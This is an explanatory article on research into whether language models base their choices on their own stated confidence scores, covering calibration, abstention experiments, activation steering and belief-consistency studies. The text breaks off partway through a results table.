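# When language models choose by their own stated confidence scores, and when they override them

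## Stated scores, choices and what it means for one to decide the other

When asked how sure it is of an answer, a large language model will write a number such as 70% or a phrase such as "almost certain". Researchers call this stated confidence (some papers say verbal or verbalized confidence). A user can also ask for a score for every possible answer, and then for a final choice. How the scores relate to the choice is an open question. The model may choose based on the scores, the scores may reflect a choice it had already made, or the two may be separate outputs that usually match.

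A model answering a multiple-choice question with four options might score A at 70, B at 20, C at 5 and D at 5, and then answer B. Each number is an option score, and the gap between the top two, here 50 points, is the lead. The answer B is an override, which is a final choice other than the one the stated confidence implies.

Overrides matter because people read the scores as the reason for the answer. Someone who sees "A 70, B 20" beside the answer A will probably check it less carefully than if the scores were 41 and 39. That is sensible only if the scores influenced the choice. If they didn't, the 50-point lead is weak evidence of how stable the choice is or what the model will choose next time. Readers can see the mismatch when a model overrides its scores, but they have no such warning when the scores and the choice agree for unrelated reasons.

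### How a model picks an option, and three kinds of confidence

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; the letter B is usually one token. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule then selects one token, the program adds it to the text, and the process repeats. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses the probabilities without sampling a token. For pairs of vignettes labelled 1 and 2, it takes the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2", rescales them to sum to one, and treats the results as the model's probabilities of choosing each vignette.

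Random sampling can explain some overrides. If the token probabilities happen to equal the scores in the example, a program that draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities will print B about one time in five by chance. A single override is therefore weak evidence of anything other than chance. To address this, researchers can repeat the question or use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

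Token confidence is the probability of the answer's token, which a researcher reads from the model's output distribution. The model never writes it down. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, read the probabilities of the tokens 1 to 4 immediately after the word "Answer:". In a separate pass, they showed the model its own answer and asked it to pick one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", which gave a single stated score for the chosen answer.

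A model can also state a score for each option, and a single reply can contain both these option scores and a single confidence figure. In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two versions of OpenAI's GPT-6 and several open models return a choice, one confidence figure and a probability for every option. They did not correct mismatches. The choice did not have to be the option with the highest probability, the confidence figure did not have to equal the chosen option's probability, and the probabilities did not have to sum to 100%. So a model could answer B, state 90% confidence, and list B at 20%.

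Stated confidence and token confidence are only loosely related. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found that six measures built from token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in the stated confidence of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. Token confidence also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and changed only that text. Across five open models and four datasets, average token confidence was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 in the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Those answers were mostly free text. With lettered options, the surrounding text had less effect on their comparison of stated and token confidence for four of the five models.

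Researchers began asking models for their confidence only recently. In 2022, Lin and colleagues showed that fine-tuning could teach a model to state probabilities that track its accuracy. The same year, Kadavath and colleagues asked models whether a proposed answer was true and used the probability of the token "true" as the score. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that chat models' stated scores matched accuracy better than their token probabilities did, while Xiong and colleagues found that stated scores tended to be overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) summarises this work.

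### Before the answer, after it, or in a separate conversation

Each new token depends only on the text before it, so the scores a model writes can influence its answer only if they come before the answer. In the reply template that Duan and colleagues used, the choice comes first, then the single confidence, then the option probabilities. A model that fills in the fields in that order writes its letter before any score.

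Confidence scores requested early and late also measure different quantities. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference for models that write a reasoning trace, the text a model produces while working towards its answer. Confidence stated before the trace estimates the chance that the model will solve the question, averaged over all the attempts it might make, while confidence stated afterwards estimates the chance that this particular answer is right. If a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten, the correct early score is 60 every time, but the ideal late score is close to 100 after a correct attempt and close to 0 after an incorrect one.

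*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared early and late confidence scores on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models. The late scores were more informative in nearly every setting, usually by a modest amount, with the largest gains in mathematics. Both kinds of score rate only the model's chance of being right. Option scores, such as "A 70, B 20", rate each candidate answer, so option scores written before the answer are the natural place to look for scores that decide a choice.

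Asking for confidence in a separate conversation keeps the request from disturbing the answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), the model answers first, then receives the question, its answer and any reasoning trace in a second call, with a request to rate how likely the answer is to be correct. The drawback is that the model now rates an answer it finds in its input, and the apparent author of that answer affects the rating. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had six open models rate each of the four options to a question in turn, placing the option either in the model's own turn of the chat or in the user's. The models gave the same options percentages 18 points higher on average when they appeared as the model's own. With verbal ratings, the difference was 27 points.

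Asking for scores first puts them first in the text, but it does not guarantee that the model was undecided when it wrote them. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a simple classifier on models' internal activations and could predict whether a model would call a tool, in some cases before it had written a single token of reasoning. They then used activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to those activations while the model runs, and flipped the behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) treats it as established that models encode answers this early. The strength of the effect varies between models. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports flipping answers by steering ordinary instruction-tuned models, but had almost no success with GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI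 model trained to reason at length.

### Three causal arrangements

In the ordinary case, the model writes A 70, B 20, C 5, D 5 and answers A. This could happen in at least three ways.

1. **The scores cause the choice.** Having "A 70" in the text is part of what makes the token A so probable a moment later.
2. **The choice causes the scores.** The model has already settled on A, and A gets 70 because of that.
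3. **One internal state causes both.** Something in the activations leans towards A, and both the 70 and the answer come from it, with no link between the two.

Under all three arrangements, the highest score and the answer will usually match, so even 98% agreement across ten thousand questions would not show which arrangement holds. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem with written reasoning. It notes that when the instruction drives both the reasoning and the answer, the missing link between the two is hard to spot in a response until they openly disagree. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to reasoning models. Both papers address the problem by editing what the model has written and checking whether the answer changes.

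The simplest way to edit the scores is to swap two of them. After the model writes its four scores but before it answers, someone changes A's score to 20 and B's to 70, and the model then continues. A companion test reverses the order. The model answers A, someone changes the answer to B, and the model then writes its scores.

| Arrangement | Swap the scores of A and B, then let the model answer | Change the answer from A to B, then ask for scores |
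|---|---|---|
| Scores cause the choice | The answer moves to B | The scores still favour A |
| Choice causes the scores | The answer stays at A | The scores move to B |
| One state causes both | The answer stays at A | The scores still favour A |

The swap can identify the first arrangement but can't distinguish between the other two, so the companion test is useful. Steering provides a third test, because changing a shared internal state should change the scores and the answer together.

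Real results will be less clear-cut than the table. Fu and colleagues expect most models to mix real reasoning with after-the-fact explanation, in which case swapping the scores would change some answers and not others. A positive result could also arise because a model that sees "B 70" in its context leans towards B, much as it would if a user said that B looked right. That would show that scores in the context can influence an answer, but not that the model's own unedited scores normally decide it.

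The shared-state arrangement has two versions, and the difference matters for overrides. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues borrow the distinction from neuroscience. In the first-order version, the model reads its confidence directly from the signal that selected the answer. In the second-order version, it evaluates the answer separately, using partly different information, so it can commit to an answer and still rate it poorly. Their experiments on Gemma favour the second version. Interfering with activations at the position that generates the answer left stated confidence unchanged, while the same interference at the line break just after the answer shifted it. They measured a single score for an answer already given, so the result does not show how a model scores its options before it answers.

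In its simplest form, none of the arrangements easily explains the override in the opening example. If the scores decide the answer, the model should have answered A. If the model had already settled on B, it should have scored B higher than 20. If a single first-order signal produced both the scores and the answer, they should have agreed. Each account needs something extra, such as a random draw, a change of mind between the scores and the answer, or a second evaluation. Disagreements are therefore more informative than any number of matches.

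### Calibration and AUROC

Most research on stated confidence is about how good the scores are, not whether models choose by them. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers group answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and gets seven right, then ten at 60% and gets six right. The gaps are 20 points and zero, and the bins are the same size, so the ECE is 0.10.

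A model that is right 70% of the time and states 70% for every answer has an ECE of zero, but, as Finlay and colleagues point out, its scores give no hint about which answers are wrong. AUROC measures how well scores separate correct answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly picked correct answer has a higher score than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If three correct answers score 90, 80 and 60 and two wrong ones score 70 and 50, the correct answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, for an AUROC of 0.83. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2025) found that GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, both from 2024, gave a confidence of 100 to every answer on a set of logical fallacies while getting roughly a third of them wrong. Because each model's scores were all identical,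 its AUROC on that set was exactly 0.5.

Neither measure shows whether the model uses its scores to choose. Suppose a model gives the scores A 70, B 20, C 5, D 5 on each of a hundred questions, and A is correct on 70 of them, B on 20, and C and D on five each. The option scores are perfectly calibrated. If the model answers B every time, it gets 20 right instead of 70, but its option scores are still perfectly calibrated, because calibration compares scores with the correct answers and ignores the model's choices. Its 20% confidence in its chosen answer is also accurate. Conversely, a very overconfident model can pick its top-scored option every time.

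AUROC can also measure how well confidence predicts the model's behaviour, if the labels are "answered or declined" instead of "correct or wrong". The two versions are easy to confuse, but a high value on one implies nothing about the other.

### Why so much of the evidence concerns abstaining

A model abstains when it declines to answer, either by picking an "I don't know" option or by withholding an answer it has already produced. Abstention is the most studied test of whether models use their confidence, partly because a wrong answer to, for example, a medical question usually does more harm than no answer. The test also needs only one confidence value per question, and a stated rule can determine the right decision. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and abstaining earns *t*. Answering with probability *p* of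 being correct earns *p* on average, so the model should answer exactly when *p* is above *t*.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues first collected answers and confidence with no way to abstain, then asked the same questions again with abstaining as a fifth option. The confidence measured in the first round therefore could not be a by-product of a decision to abstain. Confidence and abstention could still have had a shared cause, so they used steering to test for one.

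Abstaining involves comparing the confidence in one answer with a threshold, while choosing between A and B involves comparing the options with each other. If A scores 70 and B scores 20, a model with a threshold of 75 should abstain, even though A leads by 50 points. If A scores 48 and B scores 46, a model with a threshold of 40 should answer, but the threshold doesn't determine which option to pick. A model could therefore be excellent at withholding shaky answers even if its option scores played no part in producing them. This is close to what we should expect by default when a model withholds an answer it has already formed, since the choice came first. The distinction is somewhat less clear for Kumaran, Daw and colleagues' fifth option, because abstaining there competes with the four answers for the same token.

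Abstention rates can mislead because they also depend on the wording of the prompt. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one point. Moon also ran a test similar to a swap test for abstaining. The prompt stated the probability that a candidate answer was correct, and the model only had to compare that number with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly, the models averaged 0.037. This tests whether a model can apply a threshold to a probability it is given, and a model could fail at that and still act on its own confidence.

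## The view that confidence governs the choice

The best evidence that models act on their own confidence comes from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a four-phase abstention study by Kumaran and colleagues. They propose that a model first forms a level of confidence in its best answer, then abstains if that confidence falls below a threshold. If this is right, confidence measured in advance should predict which questions the model will decline, and changing either the confidence or the threshold should change how often it declines.

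### Predicting abstention from earlier confidence

The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are difficult for models. Kumaran and colleagues made them multiple choice by having a smaller Gemma model write three wrong options for each, one similar to the right answer, one dissimilar and one unrelated. For a question asking who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, the wrong options were Kazuo Tanaka, Linus Pauling and Golden Gate. They used 1,000 of these questions in the experiment and another 1,000 to calibrate the token confidence, which was far too high before calibration. To calibrate it, they divided the model's raw token scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. This flattens the probabilities without changing which option is most probable.

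In phase 1, GPT-4o had to pick one of four options and got 63.7% of the questions right. Phase 2 used the same questions but added a fifth option, abstaining. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one, and an instruction to choose option 5 if no answer was clearly correct. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 69.1%, a small gain over phase 1 given how many it skipped.

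The researchers then fitted a logistic model, a standard way of predicting a yes-or-no outcome:

Pr(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Confidence here is the calibrated token confidence in the option GPT-4o picked in phase 1, before it could abstain. Difficulty is the share of 20 further runs, with the options shuffled, in which GPT-4o answered the question correctly. The function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half when the sum in the brackets is zero. Setting that sum to zero and solving for confidence gives the level at which the model is as likely to abstain as to answer. Kumaran and colleagues call this the indifference point and put it at about 77% for GPT-4o.

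The model shifted gradually from abstaining to answering around 77% confidence. The size of β₁ sets how gradual the change is, and for GPT-4o it implies a curve about 20 percentage points wide. On such a curve, the model would abstain 73% of the time at 57% confidence and 27% of the time at 97%. A ten-point rise in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by roughly 12 points. The rule is therefore a tendency that any single decision can go against. A similar tendency might apply to the gap in confidence between two answers, but these experiments concern a single confidence and a threshold.

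The gradual slope is better supported than the exact figure of 77%, which comes from a regression that includes difficulty as well as confidence. The paper also gives coefficients for a regression with confidence as the only predictor (β₀ = 2.746, β₁ = −4.871), and these put the indifference point at 56%. Difficulty had only a marginal effect, so it's hard to see how adding it could move the indifference point by about 20 percentage points.

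A model could also produce this pattern without using confidence, for example by abstaining on questions that look hard or obscure. To check, the researchers compared confidence with three other predictors: the question's difficulty, how closely it matched text retrieved from Wikipedia (a measure of how accessible the relevant knowledge was), and ten numbers summarising its wording and topic. They scored each by pseudo-R², a measure of fit that is zero when a predictor is no help. Confidence scored 0.106, difficulty 0.019, the wording and topic measures 0.017 and the Wikipedia match 0.005. When they put all the predictors in one statistical model, the effect of confidence was about ten times that of any other predictor.

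Confidence predicted GPT-4o's abstaining clearly better than anything else the researchers tried. But its score of 0.106 is not high, and the full model reached only 0.139, so much of the abstaining remained unpredicted.

When phase 2 added the option to abstain, GPT-4o's phase 1 choice remained its favourite among the four real options in 82% of trials, so the added option changed its favourite in nearly one question out of five. In all four models the researchers analysed, the probabilities of the real options shifted more on questions where the model went on to abstain. They take this as a sign that the model reassesses its options when its confidence is low. The confidence measured in phase 1 is therefore only an approximation of the model's confidence when it makes its phase 2 decision.

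### Steering Gemma towards and away from an answer

Confidence could predict the model's choice because a common cause affects both, so phase 3 intervened on the model's internal activations by steering them. OpenAI does not give access to GPT-4o's internals, so the researchers used Gemma 3 27B.

1. They recorded Gemma's activations at the last token of the phase 2 prompt, just before it answered, on questions kept separate from the later test.
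2. They kept only the questions that Gemma had answered correctly, and for each one subtracted its token confidence in abstaining from its token confidence in the best real option.
3. They ranked the questions by this margin and took 25 from the top 75 and 25 from the bottom 75, chosen so that options 1 to 4 came up about equally often in each group. Mean confidence in the answer was 0.64 in the high group and 0.29 in the low group.
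4. They averaged the activations in each group and subtracted the low average from the high one. The result is the high-confidence direction, and reversing its sign gives the low-confidence direction.
5. They ran Gemma on 500 held-out questions and added one of the two directions at a single layer, scaled to 3% of the usual size of the activations there and then multiplied by a strength between 0.5 and 2.

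If incorrect answers had been included, the direction might have captured the difference between knowing and not knowing the answer. Balancing the options keeps the direction from encoding the choice of a particular option, such as option 3.

Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence cut it to 7.0% (both averaged over layers 30 to 40). Accuracy on the questions Gemma answered fell from 59.2% at the low-confidence end to 53.7% at the high-confidence end, as one would expect if steering made Gemma attempt questions it would otherwise have skipped.

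Steering might have affected how often Gemma abstained by raising its confidence in its answers or by changing how much confidence it needed before answering. Kumaran and colleagues tried to separate the two with a mediation analysis, which splits an effect among the routes it could have taken. They measured the first route by how far steering shifted token probability from the abstain option to the best real option, and the second by how much the chance of abstaining changed at a fixed level of confidence. The first route accounted for 67.1% of the effect and the second for 26.2%. When they controlled for question difficulty, the first figure rose slightly, to 71.0%.

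The first route's 67.1% share is weaker evidence than it looks, because a large share was close to guaranteed. Gemma always gave its most probable answer, so it abstained when token 5 was more probable than each of the other four. The measure for the first route is the change in the gap between the best real option and token 5, and the sign of that same gap determines whether Gemma abstains. The analysis describes how the output probabilities changed, but it can't show that confidence came first and the decision followed.

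The steering result doesn't depend on the mediation analysis. Adding a direction midway through the network changed abstention by almost 60 points. It is less certain that the direction represents only confidence. The researchers built it from prompts that already offered the abstain option, and the margin they ranked by includes the probability of abstaining, so the direction could partly encode a preference for or against option 5. They argue that a steering direction should come from the setting where it will be used. However, the two groups differed more in their confidence in the answer (35 points) than in their confidence in abstaining (15 points), which somewhat supports the confidence interpretation.

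A bigger limit is that Gemma wrote no confidence score in this experiment, so the experiment could not test whether it would follow or ignore one. Phases 2 and 3 used token confidence, and steering altered an internal state.

### Giving the model a threshold

Phase 4 varied the threshold without manipulating the model's confidence. The prompt told the model to choose an answer, silently rate the probability that it was correct from 0 to 100, and output the answer only if the rating was above a stated percentage. Otherwise the model was to output 5, which now meant asking a better-informed model for help. The threshold ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, over 11,000 trials with GPT-4o. The model still wrote no score, because its whole reply was one token, so any rating it formed existed only in its activations.

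GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose. Its phase 1 confidence also affected its choice at every threshold, about as much as the threshold did, and adding confidence to a model that used only the threshold raised pseudo-R² from 0.105 to 0.241. But GPT-4o did not follow the rule as written. At a confidence of 80%, a model following the rule would be undecided only when the threshold was also 80%, whereas GPT-4o was already abstaining half the time at a threshold of 46%.

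The other models used different amounts of caution:

| Model | Abstained in phase 2 | Token confidence at the indifference point, phase 2 | Threshold at which the model abstained half the time when its token confidence was 80%, phase 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 77% | 46% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 68% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 38% | 54% |

Only DeepSeek came near 80% in the last column, and its switch from answering to abstaining was the most gradual of the four. The researchers also ran a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, but left it out of the analysis because it abstained only 4% of the time in phase 2. This was reasonable, since there was almost no abstention to model, but it limits the finding to models that abstain when offered the chance.

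Gemma needed a different prompt. With the wording used for the other models, it abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no statistically significant effect. The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases of the instruction. Thirteen produced abstention rates above 80% when the threshold was 100%, and the researchers kept the one that produced 100% abstention. Selecting a prompt this way builds in part of the threshold effect but not an effect of confidence. Confidence had a real but modest effect for Gemma, as adding it to the threshold as a predictor raised pseudo-R² from 0.342 to 0.368.

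The reason for Gemma's failure with the first prompt is debatable. Kumaran and colleagues attribute it to differences in how well models follow instructions, and say that confidence governed abstention in every model "once the behavior was elicited". A less generous reading is that confidence hardly governs the choice if rewording the request can remove its effect. The first reading seems better to the extent that most of the paraphrases worked, though Moon's results with small models also showed wording having more influence than the threshold. A stated threshold is also an easy case, because the model doesn't have to work out when answering is worth the risk. Some models barely react when they are told only the penalty for a wrong answer.

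GPT-4o's token confidence correlated with abstention at −0.91 when measured during phase 4, with the threshold in the prompt, compared with −0.69 when measured in phase 1. Once the researchers accounted for the phase 4 confidence, the threshold explained little more about when the model abstained. The phase 4 probabilities already included the effect of the threshold instruction, so they reflected the decision as much as they informed it. A study that measures confidence and choice at the same time can therefore find a strong correlation without showing which came first.

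### What stated confidence added

Kumaran and colleagues also collected stated confidence by having each model rate its own phase 1 answer on a ten-phrase scale. These ratings were a poor guide to correctness, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60 across the four models, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token confidence.

The stated ratings were much better at predicting abstention. For all four language models, adding the stated rating to a statistical model that already included token confidence, difficulty and the other controls raised the pseudo-R² for phase 2 abstention by 0.035 to 0.064. Token confidence also added 0.031 to 0.087 on top of the stated rating. For Gemma and Qwen, the stated rating was the better single predictor. Phase 4 showed the same pattern, except that stated confidence added almost nothing for DeepSeek (0.002).

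This is the study's most direct evidence that stated confidence is related to action, but the stated phrase itself cannot have caused the decision. The phase 2 prompt contained only the instructions, the question and the options, so the model could not see that it had earlier picked a phrase such as "highly likely". The natural explanation is that something in the model's processing of the question influences both the rating and the decision.

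Kumaran and colleagues trained simple linear predictors on Gemma's activations from just before it answered in phase 1. These predictors explained 39% of the variance in the stated ratings and 58% of the variance in token confidence. Adding either confidence measure to the activations did little to improve predictions of the other. Activations from the end of the question, before the options appeared, explained essentially none of the variance in either measure. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that each measure captures part of a single, richer internal representation of confidence.

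But the same activations still predicted phase 2 abstention after the researchers removed what token and stated confidence could account for, with an AUROC of 0.77. The AUROC was 0.75 when they also removed the probabilities of all four options and the gap between the top two. The activations came from phase 1, when the model had no option to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues leave open what this extra signal is. It may be a part of confidence that neither measure captures, or something else about the question, such as a topic on which the model tends to be cautious, although controlling for topic barely reduced the signal. A signal this large makes it hard to say that the measured confidence governs the decision rather than contributes to it.

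Another possible explanation for a rating that predicts abstention well but correctness badly is that the rating reflects how ready the model is to stand by an answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* interprets it this way.

### Decisions to take on a task

Stated confidence alone gives the view some support in a different kind of decision, whether to accept a contract. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine contracts to write Python code. A model earned a dollar if it succeeded and lost a dollar if it failed. For each contract, the model stated its probability of success and then decided whether to accept. The researchers chose tasks of which each model could solve about half, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

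Barkan and colleagues found that all the models were overconfident, and that many lost money or broke even as a result. Given their stated probabilities, though, the models' decisions were close to rational. Stated confidence strongly predicted which contracts a model took, and each model's choices could be described as maximising an expected payoff with some aversion to risk. The errors came mainly from the probability estimates rather than from how the models used them.

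This account relies heavily on risk aversion. After a few failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut the share of contracts it accepted to about half, while its stated chance of success fell much less. A risk-averse agent near its threshold would behave that way, since a small fall in confidence can change many decisions. But the same thing would happen if the failures made the model more cautious directly, regardless of its stated confidence. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that stated confidence may not be the "true confidence" behind the decisions, and they observed stated confidence and decisions together without changing either.

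### One belief behind sixteen answers

The decisions so far concern the model's own chance of being right. A model can also act on a belief about the world. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether such decisions are consistent with the model's stated probability, using nine models from Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

The experiments used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient profile and judged whether the person had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read the materials of a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would have the higher average outcome.

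The model answered 16 separate prompts for every case. One asked for a probability between 0 and 1, and two asked for a likelihood on a five-step scale. The other 13 asked for decisions. In the medical domain, for example, one asked whether to screen the patient. Four instructed the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3%, four described how bad it would be to miss a sick patient relative to screening a healthy one, and four offered a bet on whether the patient was ill.

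The thresholds, costs and bets are mathematically equivalent. Suppose a bet wins *r* points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. If the probability of disease is *p*, accepting the bet gains *rp* − (1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive when *p* is above 1/(*r* + 1). The cut-off for screening is the same when a missed case costs *r* times as much as a needless test. So an agent that maximizes its average result should make the same decision whether it is given a threshold of 20%, a bet that pays 4 to 1, or a missed case that costs four times as much as a needless test.

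Smolin and Wilder then asked whether a single number per case could account for all 16 answers. They call this number *z* and interpret it as the model's degree of belief that, say, the patient is ill. They don't observe *z*, but infer it from the answers. The stated probability is a noisy report whose average is *z*. For each yes-or-no decision, the model relating belief to action is

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of *z*

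where the log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and β must be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. The belief at which the model is equally likely to act or not is the one that makes the right-hand side zero. With α = 2.77 and β = 2, that point is 20%. A belief of 10% would then produce the action about 16% of the time, and a belief of 40% about 88% of the time. A larger β makes the switch sharper.

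It is important to keep the formula this simple because a sufficiently flexible one could fit almost any behaviour to a single number, and the fit would then mean very little. Smolin and Wilder also tried a more flexible curve and a version with two hidden numbers per case, but neither predicted better than the simple formula.

To test the model, they inferred *z* for new cases from the three likelihood answers and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two levels, so guessing again scores 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95 and explained 60% to 90% of the variance in the models' answers. Predictions for weaker models scored much lower, and across the nine models predictability broadly rose with general capability. In charts of individual models,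 a weak model's chance of acting rises gradually with its inferred belief, while a strong model's jumps near a threshold.

The strongest language models' choices remained predictable in settings that weren't used to fit the predictive model. When the researchers fitted it on two ways of posing the decision and tested it on the third, or fitted it on two domains and tested it on the third, AUROC was still close to 1. For weaker language models, the predictions got much worse.

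They also measured how well the stated probability predicts on its own. They inferred *z* once from that number alone and once from all the other answers, then compared how far above chance the resulting predictions were. For example, if the full set of answers reached a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone reached 0.87, the stated probability would recover 0.37 of the 0.40 above the chance level of 0.50, or about 93%. The actual share was over 90% in the best models and substantially lower in weak ones. This is encouraging for anyone who can ask a capable model only one question about what it thinks.

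A model's choices can follow the order of its stated confidence scores but not the threshold it was given. For example, a model told to act on any patient above 5% might act on one at a stated 30% but decline another at 10%. Smolin and Wilder checked for this by comparing the inferred thresholds with the ones in the prompts. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructions and behaved much the same whether the prompt stated the threshold outright, described it through costs or posed it as a bet. Weaker models used different thresholds for the three versions, often requiring a stronger belief before accepting a bet. Some risk aversion could explain that, and Smolin and Wilder don't call it irrational. All the instructed thresholds were 33.3% or lower, so the study provides less evidence about decisions that require a belief well above 50%.

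The finding that one number is enough seems to conflict with the results of Kumaran and colleagues, who needed both stated and token confidence to predict abstention. Differences between the studies could explain this. Smolin and Wilder let the model reason in writing before every answer, and token confidence was not among their 16 outputs. Kumaran and colleagues used older models limited to a single token, and asked them about their own answers. Writing out the reasoning may make a model's signals agree with one another before it answers, but neither study tested that.

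### Why prediction leaves the cause open

Suppose a model reads the Werewolf transcript and writes 0.7 as the probability that Jamie is a werewolf. In another conversation, it reads the same transcript and votes to eliminate Jamie. An observer who saw the 0.7 could have predicted the vote, but the 0.7 was not in the model's context when it voted. Smolin and Wilder's 16 answers all have this form. The conversations share only the transcript and the model's weights, so the agreement must come from those. Changing the 0.7 to 0.2 in the first conversation would not have changed the vote in the second.

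High predictability therefore supports coherence, meaning that the model's answers are consistent with one another, as if they came from one opinion. The result could easily have gone the other way, as it partly did for the weaker models, and it rules out the idea that a capable model's stated probabilities are unrelated to what it does. But the researchers inferred *z* from behaviour, and their method does not require any single state inside the model to correspond to it. Smolin and Wilder say explicitly that they are assessing beliefs as a tool for prediction, and that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that models have beliefs.

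The researchers ran one test that comes closer to showing what causes the decision. If a decision draws on information missing from the inferred belief, it should help predict the truth even when that belief is held fixed. For example, if the inferred belief were the same for two patients but the model chose to screen only one, the two would differ in how likely they were to be ill. For the most capable models, this leftover information was small, below 5% on the researchers' scale. So these models' decisions and stated probabilities seem to reflect information about the case in much the same way. The stated probability could still play no part in the decision, since the same information could affect each separately.

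Another of Smolin and Wilder's experiments shows that a model's written reasoning can affect both its stated probability and its decision. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several different lines of reasoning about the same case, without asking for a probability, and then sampled several stated probabilities after each one. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. Stated probabilities and decisions generally predicted each other better when both followed the same line of reasoning than when they followed different ones, sometimes by a wide margin. If a model's reasoning mentions Jamie's evasiveness, the model will tend to state a higher probability and to vote against Jamie, so the two can move together even if the probability doesn't influence the vote.

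## The view that stated confidence reports a commitment already formed

In the four-phase abstention study, models' stated confidence ratings predicted abstention much better than they predicted correctness. The commitment view explains this by proposing that a model first chooses an answer and becomes committed to it then or soon after. When asked for a confidence score, the model reports the strength of that commitment on a scale that is supposed to measure the chance of being right.

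Dharshan Kumaran, the first author of the four-phase study, tested this explanation in June 2026 in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. The design comes from experiments in which a rodent picks one of two ports by smell, then either waits for a delayed reward or gives up and starts again. Each trial with a language model used three separate calls:

1. The model answered a question.
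2. It saw the question and its answer, and rated how likely the answer was to be correct, with one of ten phrases or a number from 0 to 100.
3. It saw the question and its answer again, and chose either to output the answer to a user or to abstain.

The rating prompt did not mention a later decision, and the decision prompt did not show the rating. Kumaran tested Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B, none of which wrote any reasoning. Each model answered four-option SimpleQA questions and ten-option science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, giving eight model–dataset pairs. Kumaran also recorded calibrated token confidence in each chosen option.

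### The decision–truth gap

The study's main measure is the decision–truth gap, which is a score's AUROC for predicting abstention minus its AUROC for predicting correctness on the same answers. Suppose a model gives five answers:

| Stated score | Answer | Later decision |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | Correct | Commit |
| 85 | Wrong | Commit |
| 75 | Correct | Commit |
| 60 | Correct | Abstain |
| 50 | Wrong | Abstain |

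Every answer the model commits to has a higher score than every answer it withholds, so the AUROC for abstention is 1.0. The correct answer has the higher score in four of the six possible pairings of a correct answer with a wrong one, so the AUROC for correctness is 0.67. The gap is +0.33. A gap near zero would mean the score predicts abstention about as well as it predicts correctness.

The gaps for the eight pairs were:

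| Questions | Model | Stated confidence, phrases | Stated confidence, numbers | Token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Gemma 3 27B | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| SimpleQA | Gemma 4 31B | +0.26 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
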